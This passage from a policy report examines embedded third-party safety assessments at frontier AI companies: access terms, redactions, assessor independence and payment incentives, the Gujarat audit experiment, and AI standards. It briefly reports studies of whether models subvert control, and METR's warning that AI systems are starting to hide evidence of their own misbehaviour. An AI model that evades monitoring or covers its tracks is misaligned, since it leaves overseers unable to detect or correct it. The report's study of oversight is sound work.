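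| Assessor | Team and duration | Scope | What the team can see | Publication and limits | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | No veto on conclusions; Anthropic can redact, and METR can say whether that mattered | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect | OpenAI's common procedure |
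| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | OpenAI's common procedure |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitors | Samples of checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records | Public findings after OpenAI redacts confidential material | OpenAI's common procedure |
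| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Editorial control, minus redactions and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

Goodfire's work looks the least like an assessment. OpenAI's researchers are its main audience and will use its findings to make improvements, so Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. Under the ISO/IEC definitions it may well be first-party. The work could still improve safety, but the public should not count it as an outside check.

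METR's access at OpenAI is limited to one training run, but within that run METR sets its own priorities and can keep changing its searches and experiments as it learns more. This lets METR follow up on unexpected findings.

### Reporting the conditions

Transluce plans to document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a 2025 AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. When assessors report against the same standard, readers can more easily compare a six-week visit with a ten-day test. However, an evaluation could meet the minimum conditions and still be too narrow to support a strong conclusion.

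Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the main conditions, and each affects how much readers can rely on the eventual report.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests, and lets readers see which questions Transluce investigated and which it had to drop.

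**Payment.** OpenAI pays for computing power, devices and office space but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

**Staff.** OpenAI must approve each member of the assessor's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could misuse this power to keep out its sharpest critics, and outsiders would struggle to tell, because a security objection is hard to discuss in public.

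Disputes go first to OpenAI's point of contact. Transluce can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models, though it will have access to at least one.

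The most damaging of these terms bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only the company is using. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise at that stage. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes this committee as supposedly having the power to halt a model's release. A serious warning could therefore reach people able to act on it, but everyone else would have to trust them to do so.

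Apollo works under a different restriction. It cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. There is a decent case for this rule, since employees may be mistaken or passing on gossip. But it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the evidence least likely to exist in writing.

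### OpenAI's terms and Altman's promise

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots and thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, but he notes that OpenAI cited the Accord in its announcement and not Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives the fullest account of the criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks employees can point out what assessors have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring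 OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who thinks a manager has hidden a problem is unlikely to raise it that way.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing fails if a company brings the auditors in to do a specific job. He also said that Altman had overpromised and that the company now wanted to quietly walk back the promise.

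OpenAI explained its terms by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

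Ahmad has a point about focus. Apollo will examine four specific claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Six people with four months may learn more by examining these claims than by investigating a large company without a set list. But they will learn only about those claims. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, came partly from weak containment, which an assessor reading alignment tests might never have examined.

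The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. It would justify starting small, but standards were just as lacking in September, when Altman made the promise, and Anthropic still admitted METR a month before OpenAI's pilots. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, which would make the pilots look like a cautious first step. Korbak will have been right if the second round has the same limits.

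### What redaction did to METR's finding

An assessor who sees a lot may be able to share only a little of it. The best example so far is METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

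METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

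When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. At twice its old speed, Anthropic gains an extra year's worth of the old progress every year, and by METR's guess AI would account for 0.8 of that year. If the true multiple were 1.3, AI's contribution would be 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 of a year. If it were 3, the contribution would be 1.6 years. The difference matters to a regulator trying to judge how much time is left.

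A reader choosing among them would want the evidence that led METR to settle on about two, but Anthropic redacted most of it. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain. Other outside experts might have interpreted it differently, but they will not get to see it. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

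Some redactions do less harm. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it left out details of an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato, writing for METR, said that these omissions did not affect its conclusions. Readers therefore need to know what the missing evidence was for, which they can't tell from the amount of text removed.

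Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is reasonable on safety grounds, because a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if careless developers used it. But a company would also want to keep such a method secret for purely commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed a particular passage for safety or for commercial advantage.

Access still did the public some good. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97,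 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but only someone who had read the private version could have known how much it left out.

### Letting people in without letting secrets out

BSA's objection that outsiders can leak secrets is serious, because a thief who tricked or robbed an assessor might obtain a frontier model. Attackers already target assessors. METR reported two notable security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access only to public models and later systematically probed METR's systems. A theft from an organisation that kept unreleased models or training methods on its own computers would have been much worse.

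Companies try to keep confidential material where it is and bring the assessor to it. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on OpenAI's devices, and METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's hardware. This leaves much less for a thief to find on the assessor's own network. The drawback is that the assessor works on machines the company controls, and an assessor who suspected the company of lying would want some independent way to check those machines. Transluce has at least secured the right to use some of its own tools and tests.

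OpenAI's protocols for screening assessors' staff include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and OpenAI's approval of individual staff members. These measures should make it harder for someone to collect secrets and take them to a competitor.

Tiered reports then control what information leaves the company. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR wrote the public version from those. At OpenAI, the board committee gets Transluce's full findings and the public gets a redacted version. Tiered reports work well for readers who trust the people who see the full findings. They would work better if some of those people came from outside the company, since a committee of OpenAI's own foundation can hardly reassure someone who distrusts OpenAI.

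Companies may also want time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. OpenAI asked for this in the principles for assessors it released in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense when the finding is a working method of defeating a safeguard, because attackers could use it the day it was published. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that a company ignored its own release policy.

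These measures answer much of the objection to letting assessors see secrets, but they help less with publishing the findings. On-site work protects a model's weights very well. If the evidence for a conclusion is itself secret, however, readers of the assessment still can't see it.

### Access is not evidence

Some people worry that the debate over access has drawn attention away from how assessors use it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. In its advice on third-party evaluations, OpenAI observes that a modern model's performance depends on the task environment and the software around the model. An assessor with full access could still build a bad test and mistake a low score for evidence that the model is safe.

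Greater access to Anthropic mostly showed METR how uncertain the company itself was. In May, METR had non-public material on automated research and still found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In the autumn, it had eleven weeks, internal data and fifteen interviews, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. Learning how uncertain a company is can be useful, but nobody should expect embedded evaluators to be more certain than the company.

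Access gives assessors evidence about a company's claim when they would see something different if the claim were false. Reading GPT-5's reasoning met that condition reasonably well, because a model that was deliberately failing would probably have left some trace of it there. Apollo's question about internal use is harder. One clear attempt at subversion in the monitoring records would disprove the claim that there were none, but finding no attempts could mean either that the models behaved or that the records are incomplete. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Apollo would have to test whether the records capture such attempts, for example by staging one and checking whether it shows up.

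The GPT-4 case is a good argument against any company that might use "access is not evidence" as an excuse to give assessors less access. The group that became METR knew which experiments it needed to run but could not run them, because it had neither the final model nor the means to fine-tune it.

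## Independence from the company being assessed

A company that lets assessors in can also decide not to invite them back. This gives it some influence even over an assessor that takes none of its money, so independence has to mean more than not being on the payroll. An assessor can depend on a company in at least five ways:

- Money: the fee, and any other income that the assessor or its staff would lose by displeasing the company.
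- Choice: whether a company that dislikes one assessor can hire another.
- Method: who decides which questions to ask and which tests to run.
- Continued access: whether the assessor needs the company's goodwill to do its next piece of work.
- Closeness: the friends, donors, former employers and beliefs that the two sides share.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, deals mostly with money and method. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also say that no frontier company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. A company could meet every condition in the letter and still choose its own evaluator.

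### An assessor that takes no fee

METR took no fee for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, so it was about as financially independent as an assessor can be. But Anthropic chose METR and can withdraw the access that makes METR's reports useful.

METR depends on the companies it assesses for access, but not for fees. Its record suggests that this has not stopped it from criticizing them. In October it called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, and in November it still published another assessment from inside the company. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had just publicly promised to admit evaluators, so expelling one for a bad review would have been embarrassing. Nobody knows how a company would respond to a finding that threatened a major launch.

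An organisation can also be more independent than the people who work for it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one evaluator on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and links to METR's own disclosures. Under the Forum's AEF-1 standard, the only question is whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer no. The question also doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or has just finished a consulting contract with it. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

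Bak-Coleman found another gap in AEF-1, which bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Dependence on a rival's money would tempt the assessor to be too harsh.

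Both gaps look easy to close with a longer questionnaire. Assessors' dependence on companies is harder to fix, because it will last as long as companies can refuse to grant access.

### An assessor that also sells the product

Accenture, a large consultancy, is a much harder case. According to Anthropic (2025), the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Dario Amodei said tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and called this its largest deployment yet. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that the companies would also sell joint services to banks, health companies and public bodies.

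Nine months later, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) combines these planned investments, and is not a fee that Anthropic will pay Accenture.

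Anthropic will nevertheless pay for the evaluations directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither yet exists. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this in the announcement itself, but the admission does not change Accenture's incentives.

The Forum published its open letter on the same day. Accenture clearly fails the condition about other significant business. It would also be hard to count Accenture as a third party under the ISO/IEC definition, since it uses Claude and makes money when its clients adopt Claude.

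Accenture has some advantages as an assessor. It knows how large organisations use AI, it can hire at a scale that a nonprofit such as METR cannot, and it has many other clients who would be angry to learn that it had hidden a fault. Any faults it reports should be taken seriously, because reporting them is against its interests. A clean report deserves much less weight, at least until an assessor without a Claude business has repeated some of the work.

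### When a false clean report pays

A simple model shows how these pressures work. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an assessor finds a serious fault and can either report it or leave it out. An honest report loses the client with probability *q*, and the client's future fees are worth *F*. If the assessor leaves the fault out, someone discovers this with probability *p*, and the assessor then loses *L* in penalties and reputation. A false clean report pays when

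*qF* > *pL*.

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *F* is $10 million, *p* is 0.05 and *L* is $40 million. Reporting the fault then costs the assessor an average of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million, while hiding it costs an average of 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million. On average, the assessor is $3 million better off hiding the fault.

If an outside body assigns assessors at random, the company can't dismiss its assessor or pick a more lenient one next year, so *q* falls. At a *q* of 0.1, honesty costs $1 million and becomes the better choice. The two options break even at a *q* of 0.2.

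Re-checking instead raises the expected cost of a false report. If a second assessor repeats enough of the work to raise *p* to 0.2, a false report costs the first assessor $8 million on average, and an honest one leaves it better off even with *q* still at 0.5. The break-even point is a *p* of 0.125, or catching one false report in eight. Heavier penalties could in principle have the same effect, but with *p* at 0.05, *L* would have to exceed $100 million, which many assessors could never pay.

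*F* should include everything the assessor stands to lose. For METR, that is mostly future access. For a firm in Accenture's position, it includes the consulting business. A bad report on Claude could also hurt Accenture's sales of Claude services even if Anthropic never retaliated. If that loss is *S*, a false report pays when *qF* + *S* > *pL*. If *S* is $3 million, random assignment at a *q* of 0.1 is no longer enough, because an honest report costs $4 million and a false one still costs $2 million. Only a rule against assessors selling the product would remove *S*.

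The model leaves out conscience, which keeps many people honest even when honesty leaves them worse off. It also leaves out self-deception, which may be more common than deliberate dishonesty. An assessor who likes the client may sincerely decide that a worrying result was probably noise.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies pay their assessors and can switch to more lenient ones. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value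 when the housing market collapsed.

The agencies might have misjudged the housing market, so the collapse alone doesn't prove that payment distorted the ratings. Comparisons between ratings are better evidence, and *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the model would predict. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged securities more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

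In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront. An agency could then keep its fee after giving a bad rating, but the issuer could still hire a different agency next time.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. They tested such a reform with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

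Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

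The sample was all 473 plants that had to commission these audits in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
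- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the control plants, without warning the auditors, to see how bad the old system was. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

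The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Readings just under the limit were still suspiciously common, so some false reporting continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. The fall was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system accounted for part of the average effect, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

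The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants after the colleges had recently re-checked their work at one, which suggests that re-checking helped too. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. For instance, a higher flat fee would do little if a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor.

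### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed. A government that wants honest assessments should therefore focus more on who hires and re-checks assessors than on finding unusually virtuous ones. Gujarat had severe penalties on paper all along (a large *L* in the model), but they did little good while nobody was checking (*p* was close to zero).

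The details of pollution inspection carry over less well to AI. A pollution reading has a legal limit and a standard instrument, so a second inspector can repeat it. Some AI tests could also be repeated, such as measuring how often a filter blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. A second team could rerun a random fifth of these tests, unannounced, on the company's own systems. But there is no standard instrument for measuring loss of control, so two honest experts may disagree, and a bonus for matching the second opinion would penalize an assessor who held a correct minority view.

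The number of companies and assessors also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, whereas there are only a few frontier AI developers and a few organisations able to assess them. An AI assessor would soon be assigned to the same company again, so random assignment would lower *q* by less than in Gujarat.

The plants cleaned up because they had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off electricity or water at about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. Today, a frontier developer that ignores a bad report faces much milder consequences, so more truthful reports might not change its behaviour as much.

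Frontier assessors also already behave better than Gujarat's auditors did. METR has published criticisms, whereas auditors in Gujarat invented readings. The experiment may therefore overstate how much would be gained now by changing how assessors are paid. It may be a better guide to what could happen if AI assessment became a routine purchase and assessors competed on price.

### Other ways to pay

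Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI similar to Gujarat's. A law would require companies to pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. The fund's administrator would assign and pay the assessors, and neither companies nor assessors would help govern the fund. A company could object that an assessor had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose a replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could block its use.

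Several remedies are possible, and each has a price.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy into a pooled fund | No company can cut off its own assessor's pay | Needs a law and a new body, which the industry may lobby or capture |
| Voluntary trust | Companies hand over the money before anyone knows the findings | The companies can decline to refill it |
| Payment by the state | The assessor owes the company nothing financially | Taxpayers bear the cost, and budgets change with politics |
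| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if a false clean report hides an insured risk | Insurers care mainly about losses they have agreed to cover |
| Assignment by a third body | Companies cannot shop for leniency | New assessors need time to learn the company, and a poor match wastes it |
| Cooling-off periods | A job offer has less pull on an assessor | Fewer experts are available in a field that already lacks them |

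The precedents are only partly reassuring. US law requires listed companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. This is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want, but the FDA is a government agency that can refuse approval.

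Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and only appointment by the regulator prevents the firm from choosing who reviews it. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust is irrevocable, but the board depends on Meta for further funding. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US government and carmakers and keeps its reviewers separate from its sponsors.

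Insurers have the best incentives in theory, because an insurer that trusts a report wrongly clearing a company may have to pay for the damage. But it has no financial stake in damage above the policy limit, and little reason to fund research into a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it anyway.

### The case for letting companies pay

Companies create the risks and profit from the products, so it seems fair that they should pay for the assessments. Even the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would use companies' money. The disagreement is over whether a company should directly pay an assessor it chooses.

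Direct payment has the large advantage that it can start now, while a levy needs a law, an administrator and rules for sharing out the work. If every assessor refused company money until a levy was in place, donors and governments would have to pay for all assessments, and there would probably be fewer of them. Company payment is also normal in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime, they would require assessors to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around.

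Based on the model, a company could make direct payment safer in three ways. It could sign a contract for several years, pay in advance and give up the right to cancel because of an unwelcome finding, which would lower *q* until renewal approached. It could let a second assessor that it had not chosen repeat some of the tests, which would raise *p*. It could also avoid hiring anyone who sells its products. With these terms, company payment looks workable for tests that someone else can repeat, but much weaker for overall judgements of risk, because a lenient judgement is hard to distinguish from an honest one.

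Anthropic could adopt most of these terms without waiting for a government, but its agreement with Accenture would break the rule about selling its products.

### Closeness without payment

A pooled fund would do little to change an assessor's personal ties and beliefs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties among AI companies, charities and the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of the evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. Some of the donors behind these charities also invest in AI companies, and staff move among all three groups. The head of Guidelight, for example, had worked for OpenAI and for a charity in the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if BP and Shell had similar ties to the groups that checked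 them.

The map shows many opportunities for influence but no case in which anyone changed a finding. The direction of any influence is also unclear. A donor with shares in an AI company gains from reassuring reports, while someone who has spent a career worrying about AI catastrophe may see signs of it too readily. Bak-Coleman also has a view on AI catastrophe, and describes predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims.

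I think the more serious worry is that assessors with the same background will miss the same problems. They might all search carefully for scheming models and pay little attention to whether the hospital's summaries leave out allergies. Their agreement would then look like confirmation.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. These would make job offers less tempting, but they would also keep out people who know from experience where a company's records are and which of its claims to doubt. A milder rule would let former employees assess other developers straight away but make them wait before assessing their old employer.

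Neither rule would change what assessors believe. The AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes a more promising way to address this, in which companies would admit several organisations with different views and expertise and encourage them to publish their disagreements.

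## Standards for companies and their systems

When assessors disagree in public, readers need to know whether they disagree about the facts or about what counts as safe. Suppose two teams test a system that summarises a hospital's notes, and both find that it leaves an allergy out of two summaries in every hundred. One team calls it safe because tired doctors make more mistakes than that, and the other calls it dangerous. A standard, meaning a published and agreed specification, could state in advance how to measure the omissions and how many are too many, so that both teams would have to reach the same verdict.

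Few AI standards limit how much risk is acceptable. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) explains that a standard may describe how to measure a risk without setting such a limit. Leaving the limit out helps the standard last as technology changes, but customers and governments can't assume that a company that complies has kept its risks acceptable. Setting a limit also takes a value judgement. In a test for racial bias, someone has to decide how much a system's accuracy may vary between groups, and engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to decide that.

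Standards also cover different things, and a certificate is easy to misread if the reader doesn't know which.

| What the standard covers | What an assessor can use it to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management processes | Whether the company has a working procedure for finding and fixing faults | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Products | Whether a system has a required property, such as resistance to attack | prEN 18282, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity |
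| Measurement methods | Whether another laboratory would get the same error rate | ISO/IEC 42119, on testing AI |
| Assessors | Whether a certifier is competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify AI management systems |

### What an auditor would check

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The first European standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems comply with the law. The verification clause in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that Europe's two main standards committees released for comment, shows how such a standard works, though the final wording may differ.

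Suppose the summariser counts as high-risk and its maker follows the draft. The company first has to turn the law's general requirements, such as accuracy, into specific features that someone can check. It might specify that no more than one summary in a hundred leaves out an allergy. Then it has to write a test plan. An auditor would check:

- whether the plan suits the system's purpose and any misuse the company could reasonably foresee, such as a doctor who reads only the summary
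- whether it gives a method and a numerical limit, or some other verifiable measure, for passing
- whether it follows best practice and describes the test well enough for someone else to repeat it
- whether the company kept written evidence of the results and of what it did about them

If the test finds 20 omissions in 1,000 summaries, the system fails and the company has to act. But the company chose the limit itself, and the same system would have passed if it had allowed 30 omissions per 1,000.

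The auditor could still object, because the draft also requires validation. Before the system goes on sale, the company must check whether its requirements are good enough for the system's purpose. Many doctors would find three missed allergies in a hundred indefensible, but the draft sets no numerical limit, so two auditors could disagree.

The clause does not set the size of the test either. Suppose the system really omits an allergy 2% of the time and the limit is 1%. In a test of 50 summaries, it passes only if it makes no omissions, and the chance of that is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. In a test of 1,000 summaries, it can make up to ten omissions and still pass, but the chance of that is only about 1%. A measurement standard that set a minimum sample size would remove most of this luck.

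Auditors also have to distinguish a standard's requirements, which use "shall", from its advice, which uses "should". The company *shall* set limits for passing, so an auditor can fail it for having none. Consulting the people whose rights the system might affect, such as patients, is only something the company *should consider*, so it could comply without speaking to any of them.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

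ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. For example, when something goes wrong, it requires the organisation to keep evidence of what the problem was, how it responded and whether the response worked. EN 18286 copies the wording of this requirement exactly, and adapts ISO's guidance on letting staff report concerns confidentially and without fear of reprisal.

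A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an outside certifier examined an organisation's procedures and found that they met the standard. The certificate applies only within a scope that the organisation defines, and the organisation can leave out some of the listed controls if it justifies doing so. A hospital buying an AI system that summarises patient notes could take a certificate as evidence that the supplier investigates faults and keeps records. It would still need a trial to find out how often the summaries leave out an allergy.

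The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation can interpret in terms of its own goals, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A fault that hurts patients but costs the supplier nothing might therefore look minor under ISO's definition and serious under the Act's. The gap is narrower than the definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society.

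The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a looser approach. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance that groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, call it the most explicit existing treatment of testing throughout a system's life, but note that nobody can enforce it. The framework leaves limits on tolerable risk to law and regulators. An auditor can use it to organise an assessment but can't fail a company against it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works on voluntary guidelines.

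China has been more willing to put numbers in its standards. In 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Companies were to test a model on a random sample of at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Precise criteria like these make assessors more consistent, even when the criteria are bad. In this case, an acceptable answer had to respect the state's political line. Since September 2025, China has also had a compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content.

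### The legal force of European standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities presume that it meets the parts of the law the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies.

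This legal effect makes European standards much more powerful than ISO/IEC 42001. In a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor how standards bodies write them.

The presumption is narrower than it may sound. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or secure. Other standards are supposed to cover those duties, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that EN 18286 is the only one finished. The rest are still in development, including the texts in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. ("prEN" marks a draft.)

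| Standard | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
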